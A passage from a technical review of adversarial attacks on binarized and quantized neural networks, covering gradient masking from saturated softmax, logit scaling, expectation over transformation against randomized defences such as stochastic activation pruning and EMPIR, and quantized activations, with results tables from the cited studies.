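$$\nabla_x \ell = \psi J, \qquad \psi = p - y$$

Each row of the Jacobian $J$ gives the rates at which one logit changes with each input value. The error signal $\psi$ is the difference between the network's output probabilities $p$ and the label $y$, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network assigns the correct class a probability of exactly 1, every entry of $\psi$ is zero, and so is the gradient, even if a small change to the input could change the logits a great deal.

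Suppose a two-class network gives a logit of 120 to the correct class and 0 to the other. The wrong class has a probability of about $e^{-120}$, or $8 \times 10^{-53}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds this probability to 0 and the correct class's probability to 1. The error signal is then zero for both classes, so FGSM returns the original image. PGD begins with a random change, but its gradient is still zero unless that change reduces the gap between the logits to about 103 or less.

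Now the attacker multiplies both logits by a scale $\beta$ of 0.02 before computing the loss. They become 2.4 and 0, and the probability of the wrong class rises to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{2.4}} \approx 0.083$$

The error signal is now -0.083 for the correct class and 0.083 for the wrong one, so the gradient is no longer zero. This adjustment, called temperature scaling, does not change the prediction, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number does not change which is largest. The original network therefore misclassifies any image that the scaled network misclassifies.

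With the scale included, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x \ell(\beta) = \psi(\beta)\, \beta J$$

The extra $\beta$ makes the gradient shorter, but FGSM uses only the signs of its components. In a two-class network, scaling never changes the gradient's direction, so it helps only by preventing the computer from rounding the gradient to zero.

With more than two classes, it can also change the direction. If $k$ is the correct class and $a_j$ is the logit of class $j$, the same gradient can be written as

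$$\nabla_x \ell(\beta) = \beta \sum_{j \neq k} p_j(\beta) \left(\nabla_x a_j - \nabla_x a_k\right)$$

The gradient pushes the input towards each wrong class with a weight equal to that class's probability. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and two wrong classes have logits of 8 and 0. Without scaling, the class with logit 8 has about 3,000 times the weight of the class with logit 0. Multiplying the logits by 0.1 reduces this ratio to 2.2, so that much of the gradient pushes towards a class the attack is unlikely to reach. A very small scale therefore avoids saturation but may weaken the attack.

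### Two ways to choose the scale

Gupta and Ajanthan's first method, network Jacobian scaling, considers the two factors of the gradient in turn. The singular values of the Jacobian measure how strongly the network stretches small input changes in different directions. The method sets $\beta$ to 1 divided by their mean, which it estimates from 100 test images. It then checks that the correct class's probability is at least a small amount $\rho$ below 1, with $\rho$ set to 0.01. For $d$ classes and a difference of $\gamma$ between the largest and smallest logits, this is guaranteed if

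$$\beta < -\frac{1}{\gamma} \log \frac{\rho}{(d-1)(1-\rho)}$$

In the two-class example, with a $\gamma$ of 120, the limit on the scale is 0.038. On CIFAR-10, the mean singular value was 35.3 for a network with binarized weights and 8.09 for a full-precision one. If the mean in the example were 35.3, the method would choose a scale of 0.028, which is already below the limit. If it were 8.09, the first step would give a scale of 0.124, which the attacker would have to reduce to just under 0.038.

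The second method, Hessian norm scaling, needs no value for $\rho$. It tries 100 scales for each image and keeps the one that gives the Hessian the largest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the input changes. If the gradient responds strongly to small changes in the input, neither the error signal nor the scaled Jacobian can be close to zero.

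For a two-class ReLU network, away from the points where a ReLU switches, the norm is

$$\beta^2\, p_1 p_2\, \|\nabla_x (a_1 - a_2)\|^2$$

A larger $\beta$ increases the first factor but pushes one of the probabilities towards zero. The product is largest when the scaled gap between the logits is about 2.4. For a gap of 120, the best scale is therefore 0.02, the value used in the example. At a scale of 0.1, the norm would be about 500 times smaller.

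Both scaling methods take little time. On a CIFAR-10 image, ordinary FGSM took 0.015 seconds, FGSM with Jacobian scaling 0.016 and FGSM with Hessian scaling 0.093. In a PGD attack, Hessian scaling sets the scale once for each image and keeps it for all the steps.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Gupta and Ajanthan tested networks with binarized weights and networks with both weights and activations binarized. They limited epsilon to 8/255 and ran PGD for 20 steps from one random start. Under the ordinary attacks, both kinds of network kept far more accuracy than their full-precision versions. The networks failed two checks for gradient masking, because more PGD steps made little difference and PGD images made on a full-precision network did more damage than white-box PGD. They passed a third check because a larger epsilon increased the success rate, which Gupta and Ajanthan attribute to the random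 start.

Using 20 random starts instead of one lowered accuracy under PGD from 26.98% to 17.91% for a ResNet-18 with binarized weights and from 78.01% to 59.26% for a fully binarized VGG-16. Neither adding random starts nor changing the step size brought accuracy to zero.

Scaling the logits had a much larger effect. The scaled columns below give the result of whichever method did more damage:

| Network | Rounded to -1 and +1 | FGSM | Scaled FGSM | PGD | Scaled PGD |
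|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | nothing | 7.62% | 5.35% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50 | nothing | 21.64% | 5.70% | 0.69% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | weights | 40.49% | 2.51% | 26.98% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | weights | 57.55% | 3.43% | 47.32% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | weights and activations | 40.84% | 19.09% | 8.57% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16 | weights and activations | 79.92% | 15.39% | 78.01% | 0.01% |
| ResNet-50 | weights and activations | 33.16% | 25.89% | 0.49% | 0.23% |

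One scaled gradient removed nearly all of the apparent robustness of the networks with binarized weights. Results were similar for three other designs, which all had 0% accuracy under scaled PGD. On CIFAR-100, with an epsilon of 4/255, five networks with binarized weights had accuracies between 0% and 2.33% under scaled PGD, compared with up to 25.71% under ordinary PGD.

The fully binarized networks still had 15% to 26% accuracy after scaled FGSM but almost none after scaled PGD. PGD can use later steps to correct errors in the straight-through gradient, so testing these networks only with FGSM would have overstated their robustness, even with scaled logits.

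Masking also varied with the network architecture. Ordinary PGD reduced the fully binarized ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.49% but barely affected the VGG-16, so binary values do not always produce a useless gradient. Scaling also helped FGSM against the full-precision ResNet-50, which suggests that ordinary networks can be confident enough to make a one-step test misleading.

Gupta and Ajanthan's measurements on 500 correctly classified images support their explanation more strongly for binarized weights than for fully binarized networks. They recorded the Euclidean length of the gradient's sign vector. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the length is at most $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55.4, which it reaches when none of the signs is zero. The full-precision ResNet-18 reached that maximum. The version with binarized weights averaged 43.9 without scaling and reached the maximum with it. If each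 image's gradient was either entirely zero or had no zeros, about a fifth of the images had a zero gradient without scaling. Ordinary PGD had failed on 29% of the correctly classified test images, so vanished gradients could account for most of those failures.

The fully binarized ResNet-18, however, was already at the maximum before scaling. Its gradients had hardly any zeros, yet scaling still lowered its accuracy under PGD from 8.57% to 0.03%. The attack must have improved there mainly through a better direction, perhaps because scaling gave more weight to other wrong classes. Gupta and Ajanthan did not publish this measurement for the VGG-16, whose accuracy fell furthest.

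They ruled out the other forms of masking by noting that the networks contain no randomness and can learn from their gradients. This is convincing for networks with binarized weights, which have no rounding step between the input and the loss. But fully binarized networks learn with the straight-through estimator, so their ability to train is little evidence about their true derivatives. The attack is better evidence, because it changed only the scale of the logits and removed almost all of the robustness.

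AutoAttack's loss, which is based on logit ratios, is another way to deal with oversized logits. PGD with this loss reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with binarized weights to 0% and that of the fully binarized one to 4.57%. The loss helped FGSM much less, leaving accuracies of 19.72% and 41.78%.

Large logits can also distort robustness estimates made without running an attack. CLEVER, which uses gradients to estimate how large a change a network can withstand, gave the ResNet-18 with binarized weights a score of 0.8585, which fell to 0.3450 with Hessian scaling. Choosing a small scale without measuring the network made the estimate worse. A fixed scale of 0.01 raised the fully binarized network's score from 0.7239 to 3.1578.

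### Adversarially trained networks and ImageNet

If scaling lowered the accuracy of every network by a similar amount, it might just be a stronger attack in general. Gupta and Ajanthan therefore repeated the comparison on ResNet-18 networks trained on seven-step PGD inputs. Scaling lowered the accuracy of a network with binarized weights from 55.10% to 53.82% under FGSM and from 41.34% to 40.67% under PGD. It lowered the accuracy of the full-precision version from 62.38% to 61.40% under FGSM and from 48.73% to 47.17% under PGD.

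The length of the error signal explains the difference. It averaged 0.233 in an adversarially trained network and about 0.006 in the ordinary network with binarized weights. Adversarially trained networks are less confident, so their softmax is not saturated and scaling has little to repair. The robustness that remains comes from the training, and binarizing the weights reduces it by about 6 or 7 percentage points under PGD.

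Scaling the logits by a fixed factor of 0.1 weakened the attack on these networks. Accuracy under PGD rose from 41.34% to 54.22% for the binarized network and from 48.73% to 61.27% for the full-precision one. The logits were already small, so shrinking them further spread the attack over too many wrong classes. A tester who tried only this scale would have overestimated the networks' robustness by about 13 points.

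Adversarial training with the scaled attack gave no further benefit. A new network's random starting weights are chosen to keep its gradients at a reasonable size, so the scaled and ordinary attacks behave alike during training.

On ImageNet, Gupta and Ajanthan found no gradient masking in binarized networks. They report that ordinary FGSM and PGD succeeded completely, but they give no figures. Fully binarized networks perform poorly on this dataset, so designers usually keep the first and last layers at full precision and add scales to the layers in between. Like the learned scale that Galloway and colleagues used on MNIST, these scales keep the logits at an ordinary size. Whether a binarized network masks its gradient therefore depends on design details such as these scales.

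Gupta and Ajanthan also acknowledge that scaling the Jacobian has no effect in directions where it is zero, although they never encountered this problem in practice. They expect the attack to work on networks with several bits per value if those networks have the same fault, but they tested it only on binarized ones. In their comparison on a small MNIST network, scaled PGD changed the prediction more often than a combinatorial attack, which searches for adversarial inputs without following a gradient.

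### A benchmark of seven binarization methods

A later benchmark, *ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), complicates these findings. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each of seven binarization methods and compared the results with full precision on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They report normalized accuracy, which is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on ordinary images. For example, a network with 90% accuracy on ordinary images and 45% under attack scores 50%.

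| Dataset and epsilon | Attack | Full precision | Seven binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | FGSM | 56.68% | 14.54% to 43.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | PGD | 7.87% | 0.00% to 4.64% |
| ImageNet, 0.003 | FGSM | 13.96% | 22.01% to 47.66% |
| ImageNet, 0.003 | PGD | 2.46% | 5.72% to 26.33% |

The benchmark gives two values for the ImageNet epsilon, 0.003 and 0.03. The smaller one must be correct, because Zhao and colleagues say that the binarized networks had no accuracy left at 0.03. Their ImageNet results therefore agree with those of Gupta and Ajanthan at the usual limit of 0.03, and the binarized networks show an advantage only at 0.003.

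On CIFAR-10, the two studies disagree about which networks look more robust. Gupta and Ajanthan's full-precision ResNet-18 kept 7.62% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, while the one in the benchmark still classified about 53% of all test images correctly at almost the same epsilon. PGD reduced the benchmark network's accuracy to about 7%. FGSM may have been so weak against this full-precision network because the network was itself very confident, but Zhao and colleagues did not run a scaled attack or report the size of the logits.

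The highest-scoring network on ImageNet used the original binarization method of Courbariaux and colleagues, which has no scaling factors. Unscaled networks were the ones with masked gradients on MNIST, so the ImageNet result may have the same problem. The network's score of 26.33% under PGD needs to be tested with scaled logits before it can be treated as evidence of robustness.

Zhao and colleagues looked for a different cause. They built a ten-class dataset from ImageNet photographs and varied the number of training images. With 6,000 images per class, the full-precision network withstood PGD better, but with 1,200 the binarized one did. Changing the image resolution did not affect which network did better. Cutting both networks to an eighth of their width also put the binarized one ahead. They conclude that binarized networks do relatively better when training data or capacity is limited.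 Those conditions could also change each network's confidence, which would affect the attack through the softmax. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

Their transfer results also differ from the earlier ones. Adversarial images made on the full-precision network did little harm to the binarized networks, but images made on one binarized network fooled the others. In the earlier MNIST results, a full-precision substitute had been enough to expose masking in the plain binarized network. A tester using transfer to check for masking should therefore also try a second binarized network as the substitute.

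Adversarial training may not protect fully binarized networks as well as it protects networks with only binarized weights. After PGD training on CIFAR-10, a fully binarized network in the benchmark had a normalized accuracy of 68.01% under white-box PGD but only 22.22% under a black-box attack that uses no gradient. Again, the white-box attack should have lowered accuracy more if the network's gradient were useful. The evidence is thin, since the black-box figure comes from 500 images and the benchmark prints the same row of numbers for the full-precision network under another attack, apparently by mistake. But Zhao and colleagues also write that PGD training barely helped the binarized network against the black-box attack.

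### Saturation in other networks

Researchers have since found the same fault in networks without quantization. *Attacking Bayes* (2024) re-tested published claims about Bayesian neural networks, which use a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. (Papers use "BNN" for both Bayesian and binarized networks.) Some of the networks had logits so large that the gradient vanished, so the researchers rescaled the logits by 100 to craft the attack and tested the resulting images on the unscaled network. After they also corrected code that applied softmax twice, ordinary PGD reduced MNIST accuracy to nearly 0% at an epsilon of 0.3.

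*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds that badly calibrated confidence can make a text classifier look robust to attacks that replace words or characters. It proposes calibrating the classifier before the test, so that the classifier's probabilities match how often it is right. On a dataset of emotional messages, training an otherwise ordinary model at a temperature of 20 still raised its accuracy under each of four attacks after calibration, but by less than two percentage points.

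*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) nevertheless reports that training image classifiers at a high temperature gives "enormous robustness" against untargeted gradient-based attacks. Defensive distillation appeared robust because it also trained at a high temperature. If the finished classifier runs at a lower temperature than it was trained at, its logits will again be large enough to saturate softmax, and an attacker can divide them by the training temperature before computing the gradient.

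## Random rounding, random pruning and mixed-precision ensembles

An adversarial image made on one network may not fool another, so some defences use several networks. They may change part of a network at random each time it runs, or combine the votes of networks quantized to different numbers of bits. The individual networks need not be robust, but the defence fails if one image can fool most of them.

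### Random binarization

In addition to their networks with fixed binary weights, Galloway and colleagues tested an MNIST network that redraws the weights of its third convolutional layer on every run. The network stores an ordinary real-valued weight $w$ behind each binary one and uses it to set a probability:

$$P(+1) = \min\left(\max\left(\frac{w+1}{2},\ 0\right),\ 1\right)$$

Random rounding turns a stored weight of 0.4 into +1 on 70% of runs and -1 on the other 30%, so its average is still 0.4. The network also has a learned scale that keeps the logits at an ordinary size, so a saturated softmax cannot explain any apparent robustness.

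Galloway and colleagues ran 100 iterations of Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack, which had already reduced almost every full-precision network to zero accuracy:

| Filters in the first layer | Random weights, error on ordinary digits | Random weights, accuracy under attack | Fixed binary weights, no scale, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8% | 71% | 7% |
| 128 | 5% | 57% | 12% |
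| 256 | 3% | 46% | 22% |

After 1,000 iterations, the smallest random network still had 38% accuracy, compared with 19% for the network with fixed weights. Galloway and colleagues explain that an attack with $n$ steps in effect attacks $n$ different networks. The attack makes little progress in any one direction because each step follows the gradient of a different network.

The results fit that explanation, which describes a noisy gradient. With no limit on the size of the change, a working attack should fool the network on every digit. Accuracy also fell by almost half between 100 and 1,000 iterations, so the shorter attack had stopped too early.

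The effect of network size supports the same conclusion. When a unit adds up many randomly rounded weights, the average total can grow in proportion to the number of weights, but the random error grows only with the square root of that number. Units in the 64-filter network add up about a quarter as many weights as units in the 256-filter network, so their relative noise should be roughly twice as large. More noise would explain both the smaller network's higher error on ordinary digits and its better result under attack.

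A transfer attack avoids the noisy gradient. Galloway and colleagues trained networks with random weights on PGD inputs, then attacked them with transferred FGSM images at an epsilon of 0.3. The random weights made the networks worse at classifying these images. Accuracy ranged from 56% for the smallest network to 78% for the largest, while binarized networks with fixed weights, a learned scale and PGD training kept between 94.7% and 96.4%.

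### Expectation over transformation

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the standard way to attack a random network. The attacker looks for an image that fools the network on average, and so needs the gradient of the average loss. This equals the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate by running the network several times:

$$\nabla_x \overline{L}(x) \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x, r_1) + \nabla_x L(x, r_2) + \dots + \nabla_x L(x, r_n)}{n}$$

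Here $\overline{L}$ is the average loss, $r_1$ to $r_n$ are separate draws of the network's random choices, and $L(x, r_k)$ is the loss when the network uses draw $r_k$.

Suppose the gradient for a pixel varies between runs, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. A single run gives the correct sign 58% of the time, an average over ten runs 74%, and an average over 100 runs 98%. If all the pixels behave like this, FGSM achieves about 16% of its full effect with one run, 47% with ten and 95% with 100.

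Taking many small steps also averages out some of the randomness. In the same example, an attack that takes 100 steps with one run per step moves the pixel in the correct direction about 58 times and in the wrong direction about 42. The wrong steps cancel most of the correct ones, but the pixel still ends up on the correct side of its starting point about 95% of the time. This may be why 1,000 iterations did so much more damage than 100 to the network with random weights.

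The attack has to average over new random draws at each step. Athalye and colleagues re-tested a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image. Its developers had reduced accuracy to 32.8% with an attack on a small, fixed set of random patterns, and had called an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the original attack had overfitted to its fixed set, and they reduced accuracy to 0% using EOT.

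Averaging finished adversarial images produces a weaker attack than accounting for the defence's randomness at every gradient step. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested a defence that mixes each image with randomly chosen others. The defence's developers had run PGD several times and averaged the resulting images, which left about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues included the mixing in the gradient calculation at every step and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

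Galloway and colleagues did not test their random network with EOT, and it seems no one else has published such a test. An attacker using EOT would draw the random layer's weights perhaps ten times at each step, use the straight-through estimator for the rounded activations, and average the ten gradients. Until someone runs this test, the 38% is only an upper limit on the network's accuracy under attack.

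### Stochastic activation pruning

A defence that removes activations at random has had such a test. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, proposed a method that works on a finished network without retraining. In each layer, it makes $r$ random draws from the activations, with replacement, and sets to zero every activation that it never draws. The probability of drawing activation $h_j$ depends on its size, and the network scales up the activations it keeps:

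$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}, \qquad h_j \rightarrow \frac{h_j}{1 - (1-p_j)^r}$$

Suppose a layer has activations of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the defence makes four draws. It keeps the 5 on 94% of runs, scaling it to 5.33, and each 1 on only 34% of runs, scaling it to 2.91. Each activation's average value stays the same, so accuracy on ordinary images does not fall much.

Dhillon and colleagues took the idea from game theory. In a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker, the best strategy is generally random. But the attacker knows the defender's probabilities and maximises the average loss. The researchers worked out that the attacker's best single step is the sign of the average gradient, which is FGSM with EOT. They averaged 100 draws in most of their tests.

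Athalye and colleagues state that the original evaluation used only a single gradient step. The March 2018 version of the paper also includes an iterative attack, which averages ten draws at each step. These are its results for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with epsilon on the 0 to 255 scale:

| Network under attack | Network that supplied the gradient | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
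| Unpruned | Unpruned | 66.3% | 50.1% | 31.0% |
| Pruned | Pruned | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| Pruned | Unpruned | 75.2% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

Attacks using the unpruned network's gradient lowered the pruned network's accuracy more than attacks using the pruned network's own gradient. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this to noise in the iterative attack on the pruned network, but it is also a warning sign of gradient masking. The result means that the pruned network's adversarial accuracy at an epsilon of 4 was at most 50.8%.

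Athalye and colleagues also averaged ten draws at each step. They reduced accuracy to 9% at an epsilon of 0.015, slightly less than 4 on the 0–255 scale, and to 0% at 0.031. A random network may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so they also tried a stricter rule that counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten of ten runs. Under this rule, accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%.

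Since both attacks averaged ten draws, averaging alone can't explain the gap between 76.7% and 9%. Dhillon and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step, so their attack took only four steps at an epsilon of 4. Athalye and colleagues used at least 100 steps in their experiments. They also fixed a fault that made the gradients explode when the backward calculation divided by numbers very close to zero. The scaling formula probably caused this fault. An activation that makes up one millionth of its layer's total has about a 0.1% chance of surviving 1,000 draws, so the network divides it by about 0.001 if it survives.

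The same fault might explain why Dhillon and colleagues found that pruning activations protected the network better than adding random noise to the weights or activations, scaling them at random, or pruning the weights at random, a result they left unexplained. The divisor used in pruning activations depends on the image and enters the gradient, whereas the one used in pruning weights depends only on the weights, so backpropagation to the input treats it as a constant. Neither paper tests this explanation.

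FGSM would not have exposed the weakness, even with far more averaging. With 1,000 draws at an epsilon of 1 or 2, it still left the pruned network more accurate than the unpruned one. Dhillon and colleagues estimated that this many draws would take about six hours for 512 images on eight graphics processors. Athalye and colleagues argue that a network is not more robust just because attacking it takes longer.

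### Random rounding tested with EOT

The published test closest to the missing one on random binary weights is in *Improving the Robustness of Quantized Deep Neural Networks to White-Box Attacks* (Farkya, Raghavan and Ziskind, 2023). Their defence randomly rounds the image's pixels to one of 16 levels, and does the same to the features that the last stage of the network uses for classification. In the simplest kind of random rounding, a value of 0.43 between levels at 0.4 and 0.5 goes up on 30% of runs and down on 70%. Farkya and colleagues allow much larger jumps. On CIFAR-10, a value can land on almost any of the 16 levels, although nearby ones are more likely.

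The defence combines the predictions from several random draws. Training rewards the network for producing different features on different draws, so that an attack on one draw should be less effective on the others. To attack it, Farkya and colleagues used a differentiable approximation of the random rounding and averaged the gradient over up to 16 draws:

| CIFAR-10 network | Draws used in the attack | Ordinary images | PGD, epsilon 0.02 | PGD, epsilon 0.1 |
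|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | not applicable | 91.73% | 7.81% | 5.54% |
| Random rounding of the input | 16 | 86.72% | 48.96% | 18.81% |
| Random rounding of input and features | 16 | 85.93% | 53.13% | 24.79% |
| Random rounding of input and features | 1 | 78.80% | 70.1% | 54.1% |

A test with one draw would have overstated the defence's accuracy by 17 points at the smaller epsilon and 29 at the larger. The true difference may be greater, because accuracy on ordinary images also changed between the last two rows. The attacker's draws can't affect those images, so the defence probably also combined fewer predictions in the last row. Accuracy under attack kept falling as Farkya and colleagues gave the attacker more draws.

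Unlike random pruning, this defence kept more than half its accuracy after an attack with EOT, though at a smaller epsilon than the usual 0.031. There are reasons to doubt the larger figures. PGD left even the undefended network with 5.54% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.1, where a strong attack should reduce accuracy to zero. The paper's text also gives the larger limit as 10/255, which is only 0.039. If 0.1 is right, then FGSM did more damage to the defended network than PGD, leaving 20.12% accuracy instead of 24.79%, which is another sign of a poor gradient. Farkya and colleagues argue that the defence at least makes attacks need more computation, since the attacker has to compute gradients at full precision while the network runs in 4 bits.

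### EMPIR

EMPIR, short for "ensembles of mixed precision", uses no randomness when it runs. Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020) started from the observation that low-precision networks seemed to resist attacks better but made more mistakes on ordinary images. They hoped to get both advantages by combining one full-precision network with two low-precision ones. All three have the same design but start training from different random weights.

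Each network votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins. Sen and colleagues also tried averaging the networks' probabilities, which worked better with two networks but worse with more than two. They limited the low-precision networks to 4 bits, so adding two of them to a full-precision network increases storage by at most 2 × 4/32, or 25%.

They attacked it with FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD and 50 iterations of the Carlini and Wagner attack. Epsilon was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets, more than three times the usual limit for photographs:

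| Dataset | Network | Ordinary images | Carlini and Wagner | FGSM | Basic iterative | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Full precision | 98.87% | 3.69% | 14.32% | 0.9% | 0.77% |
| MNIST | EMPIR | 98.89% | 86.73% | 67.06% | 18.61% | 17.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Full precision | 74.54% | 13.38% | 10.28% | 11.97% | 10.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | EMPIR | 72.56% | 48.51% | 20.45% | 24.59% | 13.55% |
| ImageNet | Full precision | 53.23% | 9.94% | 10.29% | 10.81% | 10.30% |
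| ImageNet | EMPIR | 55.09% | 29.36% | 21.65% | 20.67% | 11.76% |

Sen and colleagues summarise these results as average gains of 42.6 percentage points on MNIST, 15.2 on CIFAR-10 and 10.5 on ImageNet. These averages are flattering because much of the gain comes from the Carlini and Wagner attack. Against PGD, EMPIR gained less than 3 points on CIFAR-10 and less than 2 on ImageNet. The full-precision baselines are also suspicious, since PGD at such a large epsilon should have reduced an undefended ImageNet network's accuracy to zero, not 10%.

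EMPIR also did better than PGD training in Sen and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, averaging 26.78% against 11.14%. But the baseline without PGD training averaged 11.58%, so the training had evidently failed. It used an epsilon of 0.3, nearly ten times the usual limit for these images.

Building EMPIR from networks trained on FGSM inputs raised its average accuracy on MNIST to 51.21%, but its accuracy under PGD fell from 17.51% to 5.17%. The same ensemble still had 33.16% accuracy under the basic iterative method. The two attacks used the same epsilon, step size and number of steps on MNIST, and differed only in PGD's random start, so the gradient at the original image must have been misleading, as it often is after FGSM training.

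### The adaptive attack on EMPIR

A vote has no useful gradient, because small changes to the image usually leave the number of votes unchanged. Sen and colleagues instead averaged the gradients of the networks that had voted for the winning class. This average leaves out any network that voted for another class, and the networks included can change abruptly from one step to the next.

When Tramèr and colleagues inspected the code, they found that it already approximated the gradient of the rounding steps, so they concentrated on the loss. They averaged the probabilities that all three networks gave to each class $i$,

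$$\hat{f}(x)_i = \frac{1}{3}\left(f_1(x)_i + f_2(x)_i + f_3(x)_i\right)$$

and ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss of this average.

The new loss does not match the vote exactly. Suppose there are two classes, and the networks give the correct one probabilities of 0, 0.55 and 0.55. The average is 0.37, so the averaged model is wrong, but EMPIR is right because two of the three networks vote for the correct class. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 1, the average is 0.6, so the averaged model is right but EMPIR is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues knew about this mismatch and expected to need a better loss.

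Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5% using 100 steps of PGD at an epsilon of 0.031. The original evaluation had reported 13.55% after 40 steps at an epsilon of 0.1, which permits more than three times as much change to the input. The new attack also used a different loss, and Tramèr and colleagues did not measure how much the loss and the extra steps each contributed.

On CIFAR-10, EMPIR kept at most 1.5% accuracy at the usual limit, so it had no meaningful advantage over an undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues give no results for MNIST or ImageNet, and they leave open whether a loss that matches the vote would reduce accuracy to 0%. They conclude that combining weak defences still appears to give a weak defence, as He and colleagues had found with feature squeezing in 2017. Three years later, Farkya and colleagues nevertheless compared their random rounding with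 EMPIR's original figures, which are a weak baseline. They reported 21.82% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, against 13.55% for EMPIR.

### Switching between bit widths at random

A vote requires every network to run on every image. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *2-in-1 Accelerator*, instead stored one network and rounded its weights and activations to a randomly chosen number of bits, from 4 to 16, each time it ran. They had found that adversarial images made at one bit width often failed at another, even with the same underlying weights. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) also reports very poor transfer between bit widths. But the 8-bit EEGNet described earlier was just as vulnerable to images made on its full-precision version.

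Fu and colleagues combined random switching with PGD training. At each training step they picked a bit width, made adversarial images for it and updated the shared weights. Each bit width also has its own normalisation statistics, which widens the differences between them and makes transfer harder. These are their results for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8:

| Attack | PGD training alone | PGD training with random bit widths |
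|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps, one random bit width | 51.17% | 65.15% |
| PGD, 20 steps, outputs averaged over all bit widths | 51.17% | 60.14% |
| AutoAttack | 47.18% | 54.56% |

The second attack is a form of EOT, and since there are only 13 bit widths, it can average over all of them. It removed about a third of the apparent gain, and increasing the number of steps to 100 made almost no further difference. The result is still much better than EMPIR's, but most of the accuracy comes from PGD training, which the original EMPIR lacked.

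The averaged attack was probably not the strongest one available. AutoAttack left lower accuracy, even though the attacker in that test, like the defender, picked a bit width at random. Fu and colleagues did not try AutoAttack with outputs averaged over all the bit widths. That combination could further reduce the remaining gain of about 7 points.

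## Quantized activations and Defensive Quantization

A network with quantized activations rounds them after almost every layer, so a perturbation passes through many rounding steps before it reaches the output. Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018) proposed using these steps as a defence in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*. They started from the linear theory, in which many small input changes can add up to a large change in a neuron's output, and expected rounding to keep such changes from growing from layer to layer.

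### Tanh quantization with adversarial training

Their quantizer applies tanh to each activation $x$, which squeezes it into the range -1 to 1, and then rounds the result to $n$ bits:

$$y = \tanh(x), \qquad y' = \frac{y}{2\max|y|} + \frac{1}{2}, \qquad y_n = \frac{2\,\text{round}\left((2^n-1)\,y'\right)}{2^n-1} - 1$$

With 2 bits, the only possible outputs are -1, -0.33, 0.33 and 1. If the largest $|y|$ in the layer is close to 1, an activation of 0.5 becomes 0.33, and anything above about 0.8 becomes 1.

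This fixed version spaces its thresholds evenly. In a second version, Dynamic Quantized Activation, the network learns the $2^n - 1$ thresholds together with its weights. Rakin and colleagues combined both versions with PGD training, and the defence depends on that training. Without it, Carlini and Wagner's attack still fooled the fixed version on every CIFAR-10 image, although the average Euclidean change needed rose from 0.12 at full precision to 0.55 with 1-bit activations.

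These are their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 with PGD training, at an epsilon of 0.031. The PGD attack took seven steps.

| Activations | Ordinary images | FGSM | PGD | Transfer from VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 87.59% | 58.16% | 48.70% | not given |
| 1 bit, fixed thresholds | 81.43% | 72.9% | 72.4% | not given |
| 2 bits, fixed thresholds | 82.33% | 71.8% | 70.51% | not given |
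| 3 bits, fixed thresholds | 84.14% | 73.18% | 63.23% | not given |
| 1 bit, learned thresholds | 83.16% | 76.09% | 77.62% | 49.18% |
| 2 bits, learned thresholds | 85.76% | 76.37% | 79.83% | 60.46% |
| 3 bits, learned thresholds | 84.17% | 74.51% | 75.01% | 60.85% |

The 31-point gain over PGD training is overstated, because the same table shows two signs of masked gradients. FGSM reduced accuracy more than PGD at every bit width when the thresholds were learned. Adversarial images made on a substitute VGG-16 reduced it far more than either attack, so the 1-bit network's true adversarial accuracy is at most 49.18%, not 77.62%. Rakin and colleagues also tried AlexNet as the substitute, but accuracy was then about 80% to 83%, so a test with AlexNet alone would not have revealed the problem.

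Rakin and colleagues also ran the zeroth order optimization (ZOO) attack, which nudges a pixel up and down and estimates the gradient from the change in the network's outputs. ZOO succeeded on 81.75% of images against the full-precision network and on none against the quantized ones. If a nudge is too small to push any activation across a threshold, the outputs do not change and the estimated gradient is zero. Rakin and colleagues gave nearly this explanation, but counted the result as evidence for the defence. Carlini and Wagner's attack also failed completely after PGD training, but it failed on the full-precision network too, so that result is not evidence about the effect of rounding.

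### Tanh and ReLU6 compared

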